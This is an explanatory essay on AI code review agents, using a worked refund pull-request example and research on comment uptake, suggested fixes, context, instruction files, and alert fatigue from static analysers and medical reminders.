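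The table seems to show that comments attached to blocks do better, but the tools also differ in their prompts and models. CodeRabbit's prompt was more than 400 words long and included an instruction to avoid generalities, while ChatGPT-CodeReview's was a brief request for bug risks and improvements. Most of ChatGPT-CodeReview's comments came from GPT-3.5, and nearly all of CodeRabbit's came from the stronger GPT-4. Among specific suggestions from GPT-4, authors addressed 25.8% of CodeRabbit's, 16.4% of ChatGPT-CodeReview's and 7.1% of ai-codereviewer's. ChatGPT-CodeReview, which comments on whole files, therefore did better than ai-codereviewer, which comments on blocks. Precise placement probably helps, but it was not enough when authors had other reasons to ignore a tool's comments. The rates are out of date, since today's agents use much stronger models.

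Sun and colleagues then trained a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, to predict which of the specific suggestions authors had addressed. They measured how much each feature raised or lowered the predictions, and found that the share of code in a comment affected them. Authors addressed 4.2% of the AI comments with no code and 23.2% of those that were more than about half code. For human comments, the rate rose from 71.2% to 89.9%.

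The paper also recommends concise comments, but has little evidence for this. The correlation between a comment's length and its effect on the prediction was −0.24, weaker than the 0.3 the researchers required before calling a correlation meaningful. For AI comments alone, length was not among the ten most important features. These results and the negligible differences that Cynthia and colleagues found suggest that length has little to do with whether authors act on a comment.

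Some projects ran the tool only when a developer asked for it, for instance by adding a label to the pull request. Authors addressed 12.8% of ChatGPT-CodeReview's specific suggestions when it ran on request and 6.8% when it ran automatically. For code-review-gpt the rates were 22.2% and 0.5%, but those are only four comments out of 18 and three out of 602. Across all the tools the difference was not statistically significant. Developers who ask for a review probably also have the time and desire to use it, so the higher rates may reflect more willing authors rather than better comments.

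Authors with fewer than about 125 earlier commits addressed 16% of the suggestions, while the most experienced group addressed 3%. The comments may have taught newcomers more. Newcomers may also have been less able to tell when a comment was wrong, which would fit the replies Cynthia and colleagues read.

### Which types of comment lead to a changed line

In *What Types of Code Review Comments Do Developers Most Frequently Resolve?*, Goldman, Lin and colleagues (2025) analyzed 4,000 comments that an AI reviewer posted at the software company Atlassian in June and July 2025. A later commit changed the exact line the comment was on for 43.3% of comments about readability, 41.9% about bugs, 36.2% about maintainability and 28.6% about design.

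Goldman and colleagues suggest that design problems need broader changes and more discussion. This is likely, but their measure is also biased against design comments. Renaming a variable requires editing the commented line, but moving a responsibility to another part of the program may not. Maintainability has the same problem, because the category includes requests for tests, which often go in a separate file.

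A language model sorted the comments into types, and it agreed only moderately with human judges (0.42 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance), so the small difference between readability and bugs isn't meaningful. The two results are still strikingly close, given that developers in the Microsoft and OpenDev studies valued reports of functional defects most.

### How a comment finds its line

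To place a comment, a review agent has to give the review tool a file and a line or range of lines. The tool then displays the comment beneath those lines. The simplest approach is to ask the model for the line numbers, as a review prompt printed in *AACR-Bench* (2026) does, but the model may get them wrong.

*OpenCodeReview* (2026) describes a safer method. The agent quotes the code it is commenting on, and an ordinary program searches for the quotation, first in the diff's new lines and then in the rest of the file. For the exact comment on the refund pull request, the agent would quote `if amount > order.total:` and the program would find line 15. The quotation has to be long enough to be unique, because the program could otherwise attach the comment to the wrong place.

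A misplaced comment wastes some of a human reader's time, but a misplaced fix can damage the code, because applying it replaces the lines it sits on. Suppose the exact comment landed on line 13, which rejects zero and negative amounts. If the author applied the fix there without looking closely, that check would disappear, and anyone who asked for too large a refund would see the message "Amount must be positive".

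AI agents that act on comments seem easier to mislead. In *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost*, Lamberti (2026) gave seven models the same requests for changes, either as a plain list or with each request tied to a line and a quotation of the code. Four of the five smaller models made correct edits more often with the second format, mostly because of the quotation. When Lamberti tied requests to the wrong code, the models followed the incorrect references and made far fewer correct edits.

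Even a perfectly placed comment may not point to the cause of a problem, because the cause may lie outside the diff. For example, the shop might have another function, `cancel_item`, in a file that the pull request does not touch, which refunds customers without adding the amount to `order.refunded`. The suggested fix on line 15 would then allow refunds that are too large, because of a fault in code that the pull request's author is not looking at. A comment would still be most helpful on line 15, as long as it names `cancel_item` and explains why it matters there.

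*OpenCodeReview* limits this kind of comment. Its agent may read other files for background but is instructed not to write comments about problems in them. This rule keeps comments close to the author's change, but it could also stop the agent from reporting `cancel_item` if the agent follows it strictly.

Repairs can also be made away from the line the reviewer commented on. In Alenezi's example of the quantity check, the full repair and the later edit that undoes it are both in a helper function, so anyone watching only that line would miss them.

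### Rewriting the vague comment

The vague comment on the refund pull request was at least brief. A wordier agent might have posted this version at the top of the page:

> The refund validation includes some useful checks but may not cover all cases. Certain sequences of operations could produce unexpected results, and gaps in payment validation can lead to financial discrepancies and a poor customer experience. I suggest adding safeguards for all edge cases.

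Cutting it down to its first and last sentences saves some reading but gives the author nothing new to go on. Moving it to line 15 is more useful, because the author now knows which of the two checks is in doubt. What the comment still lacks is the problem itself. A better version, attached to line 15, would read:

> This ignores earlier refunds, so staff could refund 80 dollars twice on a 100-dollar order.
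>
> Suggested fix: `if amount > order.total - order.refunded:`

The author can confirm the bug by comparing line 15 with line 18, where the function adds each refund to the running total. The 80-dollar refund example makes that check quick. Comments with such scenarios were useful slightly less often in Cynthia and colleagues' data, but scenarios did not significantly predict usefulness once the regression controlled for other characteristics. A scenario is still probably the best way to explain a bug that appears only after a certain sequence of events.

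The rewrite is shorter because the agent has worked out what is wrong. An instruction to write less would not have produced it. The author should still test the fix, because it is correct only if `order.refunded` includes every earlier refund.

### Do suggested fixes cause uptake?

A suggested fix probably makes an author more likely to act, because it saves typing and removes doubt about what the reviewer wants. The link between suggested fixes and action appeared for both functional and evolvability comments. Sun and colleagues found a similar link for code in general, in both human and AI comments.

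Some problems are much easier to fix in a comment than others. The spelling nitpick on line 16 needs a single corrected word, so any agent could supply it and any author could accept it in seconds. The fault that all five comments missed, where line 17 sends the money before line 19 saves the record, is harder to fix. The author would have to decide how to record a pending payment and what to do if the payment company doesn't answer. An agent that found this fault might well describe it without offering code, and the author might put off fixing it. Comparing the two comments would then credit the suggested fix with a difference that came from the problems themselves.

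People seem to save suggested fixes for the easier cases. *How Do Developers Use Code Suggestions in Pull Request Reviews?* (Bouraffa, Pham and Maalej, 2025) sorted 1,775 suggested fixes from open-source projects and found that only 8% repaired a defect. Nearly half made small improvements to code that already worked, and most of the rest concerned documentation or style. Cynthia and colleagues separated functional from evolvability comments, which removes some of this bias, but their regression doesn't measure how hard a problem is to fix. An agent may also be more likely to offer code when it has understood the problem, in which case the fix is partly a sign that the comment is correct.

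Differences between agents could distort the comparison too. Zhong and colleagues found that 86.4% of Cursor's comments named a weakness without proposing an improvement, whereas most agents usually did both, so whether a comment includes a fix depends partly on which agent wrote it. This probably has little effect on the odds ratio of 1.62, because Copilot dominates the data and a model of Copilot's comments alone gave similar results.

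A stricter count of how often authors adopted suggested fixes is less encouraging. Zhong and colleagues examined 113,684 suggested fixes from 300 open-source projects. They counted a fix as adopted only if a later commit changed the same line, brought it closer to the suggested code than to the original, and survived until the pull request was merged. Authors adopted 56.5% of the fixes suggested by people and 16.6% of those suggested by AI agents. For fixes to defects alone, the figures were 53.7% and 16.7%. People and agents used the same format, so the difference cannot be due to the format. But people used it in only 21% of their threads, compared with 57% for agents, and may have kept it for cases where they were sure.

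The 16.6% is also far below the 75.5% of comments with fixes that Cynthia and colleagues classed as useful. The two studies cover different projects and agents, and Zhong and colleagues counted every fix in an unmerged pull request as a failure. Even so, the gap suggests that authors often close a thread without using the suggested code, either because they solve the problem another way or because they decide to ignore it.

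A randomised experiment could settle the question, and Meta has run something close to one. Its system writes patches in response to human review comments. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (Maddila, Ghorbani and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which Meta showed these patches on a random selection of code changes. Reviews took more than 5% longer with the patches, because reviewers stopped to check them. Meta then collapsed the patches for reviewers while still showing them to authors, and a second trial found no significant slowdown, but also no significant saving in the total time from submission to close.

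With a later model, authors applied a patch for 19.7% of the comments that called for a code change. The trials measured the burden that suggested fixes place on reviewers, but not how much the fixes increase uptake, because they did not compare how many comments led to a repair with and without a patch. An experiment could measure this by taking comments for which an agent had already written a fix, hiding the fix from a random half of the authors, and counting the problems each group repaired.

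Until someone does that, the 11-percentage-point gap between comments with and without a fix is best read as an upper estimate of the effect of a suggested fix for an agent like Copilot. Some of the gap is probably a real effect, because applying a correct one-line fix is less work than writing it. The rest comes from problems that authors would have fixed anyway.

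## Relevance and knowledge of the project

A comment can be correct, short and attached to the right line but still be irrelevant to the project. The email remark on the refund pull request is irrelevant because the payment company sends the email, which the code does not show. To avoid such comments, a reviewer needs to know what the team intends, which problems it has accepted and what other parts of the system already do.

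### Why a correct comment can be irrelevant

Lin and colleagues collected developers' replies to CodeRabbit that show several ways this happens. In one project, CodeRabbit asked for error handling around a call to another service, and the developer replied that the code was a prototype and left it out on purpose. In another, it offered to condense a run of similar test lines into a loop, but the developer found the longer version readable enough. It also pointed out an outdated library that the team was already tracking, even though the developer had previously asked it to file an issue about that library.

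A comment can also concern something outside the change. CodeRabbit flagged the styling syntax in a pull request meant only to restructure one component, and the developer called the comment out of scope. This is a weaker reason to dismiss a comment than the others, because the fault may be real. The developer may still reasonably want to deal with it separately.

A comment about a problem that other code already prevents is usually a false alarm. For example, CodeRabbit warned that a page might request more results forever, but the server decides when to stop. Lin and colleagues traced 43.0% of the false alarms to a poor understanding of the system's design or behaviour, and another 10.3% to code in other files. In 43.4%, the agent had misread the code under review, an error that knowledge of the project would not have prevented.

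As the tool improved, poor relevance accounted for a larger share of rejections. Between September 2023 and September 2025, the share of rejections in which a valid comment conflicted with the developers' intentions or preferences rose by about 0.3 percentage points a month, and the share involving invalid comments fell at the same rate.

### Generic comments

A reviewer that knows little about a project can always give advice that fits almost any change. Crupi, Tufano and Bavota (2026), in *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review*, measured how often ChatGPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model that is now well behind the best, did this. They read 739 comments by human reviewers on merged pull requests in popular Java and Python projects and kept the 447 that recommended an improvement. They then gave the model each file those comments concerned and its diff, and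 asked it to list any issues or answer "none".

The model made about 2.4 times as many suggestions as the human reviewers, but only 10% of the human suggestions had an exact match among them. The figure rises to 23% if it includes cases where the model identified the same problem but was vague about it or proposed a different solution. In one pull request, the author had changed the kind of value a constant held, so a reviewer wanted the word "time" in its name changed to "duration", but the model did not mention this.

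Suggestions that no human reviewer made can still be good ones. Crupi and colleagues read 292 of the model's 1,189 unmatched comments and were able to judge 269 of them:

- They considered 115 (43%) meaningful. One of these caught a bug that the human reviewers had missed, where code meant to shorten a list of failed website domains overwrote the list of renewed ones.
- They considered 68 (25%) not meaningful. One complained of duplicate log messages that could never appear together.
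- They considered 86 (32%) generic. Of these, 44 asked whether further changes were needed, 34 asked the developers to double-check the change, and 8 summarised it.

The vague comment on the refund pull request, "Consider reviewing this logic", is generic in this sense. Such comments are rarely false, so they do not lower a precision score based on correctness. However, it still takes the author time to work out whether there is anything to fix.

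The 43% is probably higher than the share of comments the projects' own developers would have found useful. "Meaningful" only meant that a comment deserved consideration, and the judges did not work on the projects. They left out 23 comments because judging them required knowledge of the project and the intentions behind the change, which the model also lacked.

Developers at the telecoms company Ericsson made similar complaints about a tool built on the open models Llama 2 and Code Llama. In *Automated Code Review Using Large Language Models at Ericsson* (Ramesh, Bose and colleagues, 2025), eight experienced developers assessed the tool's reviews of ten Java methods. They criticised some reviews as irrelevant, incorrect or too verbose, and saw no need for explanations of what a method did. Nine developers then used the tool in their daily work for 15 days. When asked what was wrong with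 unsatisfactory reviews, four said the reviews sometimes just explained the code, three said they focused on irrelevant areas and two said they were factually wrong. Four of the nine said the tool saved them time.

These groups are too small to show how common each fault is. However, the prompt in the first survey specified fewer than 50 words, and developers still complained of verbosity. The model may have ignored the limit, but even a comment within it is too long if it repeats what developers already know.

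### Does more context help?

Crupi and colleagues tried to remedy this by showing the model more of the project for 155 of the pull requests, but the results got worse. They added the title and description, every file in the change, and as many imported files as would fit.

| Result | One file and its diff | Whole pull request and imported files |
|---|---|---|
| Human suggestions matched | 10% | 4% |
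| Matched at least partly | 23% | 6% |
| Pull requests with no issue raised | 4% | 56% |
| Unmatched comments judged meaningful | 43% | 31% |
| Judged not meaningful | 25% | 48% |
| Judged generic | 32% | 21% |

Human reviewers had found something to improve in each of these pull requests, so the model missed at least one improvement in each of the 56% it didn't comment on.

Some newer models showed the same pattern. In *SWE-PRBench*, Kumar (2026) tested eight models on 100 pull requests and scored their findings mainly against the human reviewers' comments. Every model did best with just the diff and a short summary, and worse when Kumar added surrounding code or outlines of the tests. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, fell from 0.190 to 0.122 out of 1. The longest prompt had only about 2,500 tokens (words or pieces of words), 500 more than the shortest, so length alone probably doesn't explain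 the drop. Kumar thinks the models focused less on the changed lines. But 2,500 tokens is a tiny part of most projects, so we can't infer much from this test about an agent that can open any file it needs.

Carefully chosen context can help. Sun, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving LLM-Based Go Code Review through Issue-List Generation and Context Augmentation*, used 1,438 past reviews of code written in Go. They measured how often at least one of a model's comments led to exactly the code change that the human author had eventually made. The rate was 21.83% when the model saw only the diff, and 25.59% when it also saw the function around the change and similar code from other files in the same piece of work. Adding the definitions and uses of every name in the changed lines did not raise the rate further.

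In one of their examples, a new function deleted builds through an old version of a programming interface, while similar code in a companion file created them through a newer one. After seeing both files, the model suggested the newer version, as the human reviewer had. Combining these comments with those the model wrote without context raised the rate to 28.00%, so context also made the model miss some problems. The human reviewers' comments scored 36.09% on the same measure.

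How an agent finds its context also matters. *AACR-Bench* reports that when an automatic search returned unrelated code, models reliably caught only what was visible in the diff, such as spelling errors. The paper favours agents that look things up as questions arise. On the refund pull request, such an agent could search for other code that refunds customers and find `cancel_item`. It still would not find out about the payment company's email unless someone had written that down.

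### Written best-practice documents

*AI-Assisted Assessment of Coding Practices in Modern Code Review* (Vijayvergiya, Lamblin and colleagues, 2024) describes Google's AutoCommenter, which checks code against best-practice documents. Google trained its model on about 800,000 examples from reviews in which a person had linked to such a document. The model reads a source file and returns a location, a link to the relevant guideline and a confidence score. The code's author then sees a short summary of the guideline with the link.

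Every comment therefore has a written basis that the author can check. The drawback is that the tool can't raise a problem that no document covers. It also made several kinds of mistake about relevance:

- **Unchanged code.** In a trial on past reviews, 80% of its comments fell on lines the author had not touched. Google filtered these out because developers rarely act on them.
- **Outdated rules.** Google had changed its advice on Python imports in early 2022, but the training data included older reviews. Volunteers who tried the tool filed many complaints within days.
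- **Unwritten exceptions.** One guideline discourages configuration flags in shared libraries. Some libraries rely on flags by design, and human reviewers do not enforce the guideline in old code. The model had not learned either exception.
- **Trivial violations.** The tool objected to missing full stops in code comments, which human reviewers often let pass.

Google blocked particular predictions because retraining the model whenever a rule changed would have been slow. Fifteen developers rated about 370 comments, which helped the team identify 17 guidelines whose comments gave authors nothing useful to act on. Without those comments, the share of positive reactions in the earlier feedback would have been 66% rather than 54%. After the team blocked five more guidelines and rewrote many of the summaries, the share reached its 80% target. Much of the improvement came from people deciding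 which correct comments were not worth making. Developers react to only about 10% of the tool's comments in code review, so these figures may not represent the rest.

### Rules extracted from past reviews

Some of a team's expectations appear only in old review threads. *From Code Review Comments to Reuse in Production* (Asada, Nakasaka and colleagues, 2026) studies Kleene, a system that turns such threads into rules. Kleene belongs to GA technologies, a Japanese property technology company. Developers run it on their own changes before opening a pull request.

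A language model first picks out threads whose point could apply again. A model then gets up to three attempts to review the original change without seeing the human comment. If it makes the same point, the team does not need a rule. Otherwise the system drafts a rule and rewrites it until a reviewer given the rule catches both the original problem and an invented example. The company collected 3,579 threads and ended up with 544 rules.

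When Kleene reviews a change, one of its agents reads a short description of when each rule applies, opens the rules that seem relevant and names the rule behind each comment. Over 65 days, 464 rules had at least one chance to come up, and the agent named 259 of them. Of those, 195 produced a comment that it did not withhold, and 94 produced one with a recorded code change. The other 205 rules may never have applied, or the agent may have overlooked them, but the records don't show which.

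Asada and colleagues also compared 12 rules with the threads they came from. Later comments had relied on 56 clauses in these rules. Only two appeared in full in the original threads, 38 added to something a reviewer had written, and the researchers could find no source for the other 16.

One of the original comments, for example, suggested a minimum and maximum number of IDs in a request. The rule extracted from it added the reason that, without a maximum, the work done for each item could use too many resources. Two months later, a comment used that reason to object to sending a notification for every record in a loop. This may well have been good advice, since someone recorded the issue as fixed, but it was not what the human reviewer had written. A team therefore has to read the extracted rules if it wants them to reflect its own decisions.

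To see what the rewriting added, the researchers built 20 test cases from five rules. Ten cases contained a problem that a reviewing model should report, five were cases where the rule did not apply, and five fell under an exception written into the rule. The model reviewed the cases with no project knowledge, with the original thread, or with the extracted rule.

| Knowledge supplied | Problems fully reported | Unwanted requests where the rule did not apply | Unwanted requests where an exception applied |
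|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 of 10 | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Original thread | 8 of 10 | 2 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Extracted rule | 10 of 10 | 2 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

Most of the improvement in detection came from the thread itself. Writing down the exception may have prevented some unwanted requests, but there are too few cases to be sure. Kleene's own checks do not cover unwanted requests, because they only test whether a reviewer comments when it should.

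### Instruction files

A team can also state its decisions in an instruction file, a text file in the repository (such as `AGENTS.md`) with instructions for AI agents working on the project. A line reading "The payment company emails customers about refunds" could have prevented the email remark.

Instructions like this one are probably more useful than general descriptions. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (2026) cites research in which agents followed explicit instructions well but gained nothing from overviews of the repository. It also reports that 74% of the directives in one collection gave no reason, which makes it hard for an agent to recognise when an exception makes sense. Most of this research concerns coding agents, so review agents may respond differently.

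Instruction files also go out of date. Treude and Baltes, whose work the same paper cites, found references to outdated code in the files of 23.0% of 356 repositories. In the project that *Codified Context* (2026) describes, outdated documents at least twice led agents to write code that conflicted with recent restructuring. The project now uses a program that warns the agent when code has changed but its description has not.

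*AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (Yang, He and Zhou, 2026) examined 2,870 pull requests that changed instruction files and found that 71.9% received no substantive review of that change. Objections that an instruction was out of date made up 2.8% of human reviewers' comments and 0.2% of AI reviewers' comments.

Yang and colleagues then gave three agents the full repositories and compared their reviews with 1,912 valid concerns that human reviewers had raised. The agents found between 1.3% and 3.9% of these concerns. They did especially badly at judging whether an instruction was needed at all. In one project, the author had decided to focus on Python 3.12 and ignore graphics processors for the time being, but OpenAI's Codex recommended the opposite on both points. The results show that an agent can have every file in a project and still miss what its developers want, but the rates do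 not apply to ordinary code, which agents review much better.

### Intent that nobody wrote down

A repository contains the code and some of the reasons for it. It may not record that a function is a prototype, that a customer has agreed to a limitation or that the team plans to replace a module next month. The refund pull request's author could have mentioned the payment company's email in the description, but people rarely explain what seems obvious to them.

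Such reasons can come out during review, because a mistaken or irrelevant comment prompts the author to explain them. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) observes that most current systems do not turn the outcomes of reviews into reusable knowledge. It proposes testing whether summaries written after each review could record the accepted reasons and the rejected alternatives. Such summaries would save a team from explaining the same decision twice, but they can't help the first time a question comes up, when the agent can only ask, stay silent or risk an irrelevant comment.

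### Learning from dismissed comments

Dismissals are a steady source of information about which comments a team does not want. Lin and colleagues used developers' replies to train small language models to predict which CodeRabbit comments developers would reject. The best model took only the comment and the diff as input. It caught 87% of the rejected comments, and developers had rejected 68% of the comments it flagged.

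Used as a filter, this would remove most of the comments that developers rejected, but also about half of those they accepted or discussed. In the full data, developers rejected about 56 of every 100 comments that received a reply. At that rate, the filter would remove about 72 of the 100, including roughly 23 of the 44 that developers had accepted or discussed.

A dismissal also doesn't prove that a warning was wrong. In *Quieting the Static*, Liargkovas, Panourgia and Spinellis (2023) studied the settings developers use to switch off warnings from static analysers. False alarms accounted for only a minor share of these settings, and many of the settings added technical debt, meaning shortcuts that make later work harder. A system that treats every dismissal as its own mistake would therefore learn to hide real problems. The reasons GitHub now lets people give for a dismissal help, because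 an agent should learn different things from "Incorrect" and "Won't fix".

Even a justified dismissal can become outdated. Suppose the author dismisses the email remark and the agent learns never to mention missing refund emails. A year later, the shop moves to a payment company that doesn't send them. The agent should now raise the issue, but nobody will correct it for staying silent because there is no comment for developers to reply to.

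*Memoir* (2026) describes a way to limit this problem for security scanners. The system stores confirmed false alarms as memories, relies more on those that later checks support, and gradually weakens those that prove ineffective. This works only if something keeps checking the findings that the memories would otherwise hide. Storing the reason for each dismissal would also help. If the agent had recorded "the payment company sends this email" instead of "do not mention emails", the change of payment company would have been a clear signal to recheck the rule.

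## How the number of comments affects attention

Authors read comments in batches, and the comments they have already read affect how carefully they read the next one. A correct, relevant and well-placed comment can therefore go unread if it is among nine weak ones.

### What another comment costs

Every comment takes time because the author has to read it, look at the code and work out whether it is right, even when it is wrong. A bad comment also lowers the author's trust. Someone who has just spent five minutes disproving a false alarm has good reason to read the agent's next comment less carefully.

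An illustrative case with invented numbers shows how this could favour a shorter review. One agent posts ten comments, of which 30% are useful, and the author reads each with a probability of 0.6. Another posts three comments, of which 80% are useful, and the author reads each with a probability of 0.9. The expected number of useful comments read is:

- Longer review: 10 × 0.3 × 0.6 = 1.8
- Shorter review: 3 × 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 2.2

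The longer review contains more useful comments than the shorter one (3 against 2.4), but the author reads fewer of the useful ones. This is despite reading more comments overall, six in the longer review and about three in the shorter one.

The result depends on the reading probabilities. If the author read 90% of the comments in both cases, the longer review would score higher, at 2.7. The two reviews score the same when the author reads 72% of the longer one. The calculation also assumes that the author skips comments at random, but someone who can spot a weak comment from its first few words loses less when it is included. The case for posting fewer comments therefore depends on whether attention falls considerably as comments accumulate.

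Many programmers believe something similar. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) builds a theory of code review from web articles and Reddit threads. In this theory, a higher review load makes reviewers look less deeply and care less about doing the job well. The theory is based on what people say, and the paper offers it for others to test.

Reviewers may also have less attention to give. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) tracked open-source AI research projects and found that human comments per thousand changed lines had fallen by about half since early 2024. Reviewer fatigue could explain the drop, but so could wordier code or AI reviewers that make the minor comments before humans do.

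### Early false alarms at Coverity

The best-known warnings about lost trust come from companies that used static analysers long before review agents existed. Coverity began selling one in 2002 and had about 700 customers by the end of 2009. Its account, *A Few Billion Lines of Code Later* (2010), reports that a tool easily caused problems once more than 30% of its reports were false alarms. People ignored the tool and missed real bugs among the false ones.

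Developers who expected false alarms dismissed complicated real bugs as false, which lowered their trust further. This cycle could start even when the reports were correct, because developers commonly labelled anything they didn't understand a false alarm. One developer rejected a correct warning about a loop that could never run, insisting that a loop always runs at least once.

The first reports mattered most, because people tended to dismiss the tool if the first few were false (the article suggests three). On the refund pull request, the author sees the vague comment at the top of the page first, so the agent makes a poor impression even though the exact comment comes next.

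Coverity aimed for fewer than 20% false alarms from its established checks and usually preferred missing some bugs to raising more false alarms. It also dropped checks whose results were hard to explain. For many years it had no checks for concurrency errors, which arise when parts of a program run at the same time, because users struggled to understand the reports.

These thresholds come from a seller's experience, and the article gives no measurements of how use fell as false alarms rose. The thresholds also concern the share of bad reports more than the total, but a large total could change what customers did even when the reports were correct. As a rough rule, customers with fewer than 1,000 reported bugs fixed them, while those with more recorded the existing bugs and fixed only new ones.

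### Google's limit on unhelpful warnings

Google turned similar experience into rules for Tricorder, the system that shows its static analysers' findings during code review. In *Tricorder* (2015), Sadowski, van Gogh and colleagues aimed to limit "effective false positives", which are reports that developers don't act on. Google later explained that these include reports of real faults that the developer doesn't understand.

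To monitor this, Tricorder put buttons on each warning. Anyone could click "Not useful", a reviewer could click "Please fix", and the author could click "Apply fix" if the warning included one. Google then calculated a rate for each analyser:

not-useful rate = "Not useful" clicks ÷ all clicks on the three buttons

Google put an analyser on probation if its rate reached 10%, and its writer had to show progress. Above 25%, Google could switch the analyser off immediately, although it usually worked with the writer instead. In 2014 an analyser that checked documentation got off probation, but a bug then sharply raised its rate. Its writer traced the cause through the click records and bug reports, and released a fix about nine weeks after the bug appeared.

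Tricorder also limited how many warnings it showed. A new kind of warning had to be rare enough not to overwhelm people. The reasoning was that a very common problem probably isn't doing much harm. By default, most analysers showed findings only on changed lines.

Google also removed severity ratings and tried to show only important findings, so that developers would not have to filter them. This exposed faults in the tools. For example, Objective-C programmers had been hiding all linter warnings. When they started reporting the problem instead, Google discovered that a linter meant for C++ was checking their files.

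By late 2014 the overall not-useful rate was typically about 5%, but that figure probably makes the analysers look better than they were because it leaves out developers who ignored a warning without clicking. On an average day the analysers produced 93,000 findings, and developers clicked "Please fix" on 716 and "Not useful" on 48. Most of the findings were on unchanged lines and never appeared in the review, and Google could not count how many findings developers saw. The rate is therefore a good measure of annoyance but not of the share of effective false positives.

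### Facebook's nightly list

Facebook's experience shows that people can ignore even a short list of mostly correct warnings. *Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook* (2019) describes how the company introduced Infer, an analyser that looks for faults such as crashes and memory errors. At first, Infer checked the whole Android codebase every night. The Infer team reviewed the results and assigned 20 to 30 issues to the developers best placed to fix them. The team believed that fewer than 20% of the reports were false alarms, which would have met Coverity's target, but the developers fixed almost none of the issues they were assigned.

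Facebook then had Infer comment on each change during code review, and developers fixed more than 70% of the issues it reported. The analysis and its false-alarm rate were the same as before.

The developers gave two reasons. During review they were already thinking about the code, whereas the list interrupted other work. An issue on the list might also have nothing to do with what they were working on, or be in code whose author had left.

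The comparison is not controlled. The nightly run covered old code as well as new, while the review comments by default covered only problems that the change introduced, and developers may care more about those. Still, 20 to 30 issues is not many when spread among several developers. People may ignore a tool because its reports come at a bad time, and posting fewer comments would not fix that.

### Which of these rules current tools keep

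Today's review agents have adopted only some of these lessons, which come from analysers with fixed rules. Agents commonly comment during review, in line with Facebook's experience, and they concentrate on the change itself, but they have been less consistent about limiting what they post.

Sun and colleagues examined the design of 16 AI review actions available in early 2025. Eleven re-reviewed the whole pull request on every run, and only three kept track of what they had already reviewed. CodeRabbit's action had a setting that made it comment even when it found no problem. It averaged 11 comments on each pull request it commented on, and ChatGPT-CodeReview averaged about nine. About 40% of ChatGPT-CodeReview's comments contained no specific problem or suggestion.

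Authors did not address the great majority of the AI comments in that study, so those comments would be effective false positives under Tricorder's definition. About 40% of the human comments would be too, so a 10% limit on unaddressed comments would be unrealistic for any reviewer that writes free-form comments. Google applied its limit to clicks, which is much more lenient.

Even Google has relaxed its standard for AI-written comments. Its target for AutoCommenter was 80% positive reactions. If the other 20% count as "Not useful" clicks, that rate would have put a Tricorder analyser on probation.

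A Tricorder analyser is also easier to control than a review agent. It looks for a narrow range of problems, so Google can switch it off without losing much else. A review agent may comment on anything, so a team that wants fewer comments has to block particular kinds or raise the threshold for posting.

### Measurements from medical reminders

Medicine has better data than software on how the number of alerts affects attention. Medical record systems remind clinicians about vaccines, screening and tests, and warn them about dangerous combinations of drugs. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) studied 112 doctors and nurse practitioners at a network of health centres in and around New York City. These clinicians received about 1.27 million reminders over three and a half years. The table compares how often clinicians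 above and below the median on each measure accepted reminders.

| Measure | Median | Acceptance above the median | Acceptance below the median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reminders per visit | 3.2 | 15.8% | 26.7% |
| Share of reminders that were repeats | 26.2% | 17.0% | 25.4% |
| Visits per year | 1,357 | 21.8% | 20.6% |

After adjusting for other differences, Ancker and colleagues found that clinicians' acceptance of reminders was 30% lower for each additional reminder per visit. It was also 10% lower for each five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that the same clinician had already received for the same patient that year. Acceptance did not vary detectably with the number of visits a clinician had.

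A 30% drop is large enough to cancel the benefit of an extra reminder. Suppose a clinician who gets three reminders per visit accepts 20% of them, or 0.60 per visit. With a fourth reminder, acceptance would fall to 14%, or 0.56 per visit, so the clinician would act on slightly fewer reminders despite having more to read. This assumes that the extra reminders cause the drop, which the study can't establish because it compared different clinicians. Those who received more reminders may have had patients for whom the reminders were less suitable.

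Other results complicate the picture:

- **Drug warnings.** Clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of these, so there was little room for a decline. Those who received more drug warnings accepted more of the ordinary reminders, perhaps because their patients had more complex conditions.
- **Familiarity.** Ancker and colleagues followed six new reminders to see whether people stopped responding as the novelty wore off. Only one showed an early peak and then a decline, and it was for flu vaccination, which is seasonal.
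- **Earlier studies.** A systematic review that Ancker and colleagues cite found no relation between the number of alerts and the share that clinicians overrode. In another hospital study, pharmacists overrode 86% of alerts after the removal of irrelevant ones, down from 93%.

Ancker and colleagues' strongest cited evidence on volume is a randomised trial of public health messages sent by email, fax or text. Each additional message per week lowered by 41% the odds that a recipient remembered a message's content. Randomisation makes it much more likely that the number of messages caused the drop, although people who remember a message may not act on it.

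More recent hospital studies link fatigue to both the number and timing of alerts. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, a review of research on medication alerts, describes a British study of nurses. Those who received more than 20 alerts per shift overrode more of them than those who received fewer than 10, though some of the data was self-reported. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, clinicians described quickly dismissing alerts that appeared when they opened a patient's record to do something else, much as Facebook's developers ignored the nightly list. One participant felt no fatigue because the alerts were so poor that staff had stopped relying on them, so a team that doesn't complain about its review agent may have given up on it.

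### What carries over to code

The finding about repeats probably applies best to code review. An agent that reviews the whole pull request after every revision can repeat a comment the author has already rejected. In the medical data, clinicians who overrode a reminder the first time later overrode 87.9% of its repeats. On the refund pull request, the author would almost certainly reject a second comment about email, since the reason for rejecting the first still holds. An agent can avoid repeats without judging a comment's quality, because it only needs to check what it has already posted.

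The 30% figure should not be applied to code review, because medical reminders differ from review comments. The reminders interrupted clinicians during a visit, while a review comment stays beside the code until the author is ready. Clinicians could accept a reminder with a click, but acting on a review comment often means editing and testing the program. Reminders also come from a fixed list that clinicians soon recognise, while a review agent can raise a new problem each time, which gives authors more reason to keep reading its comments.

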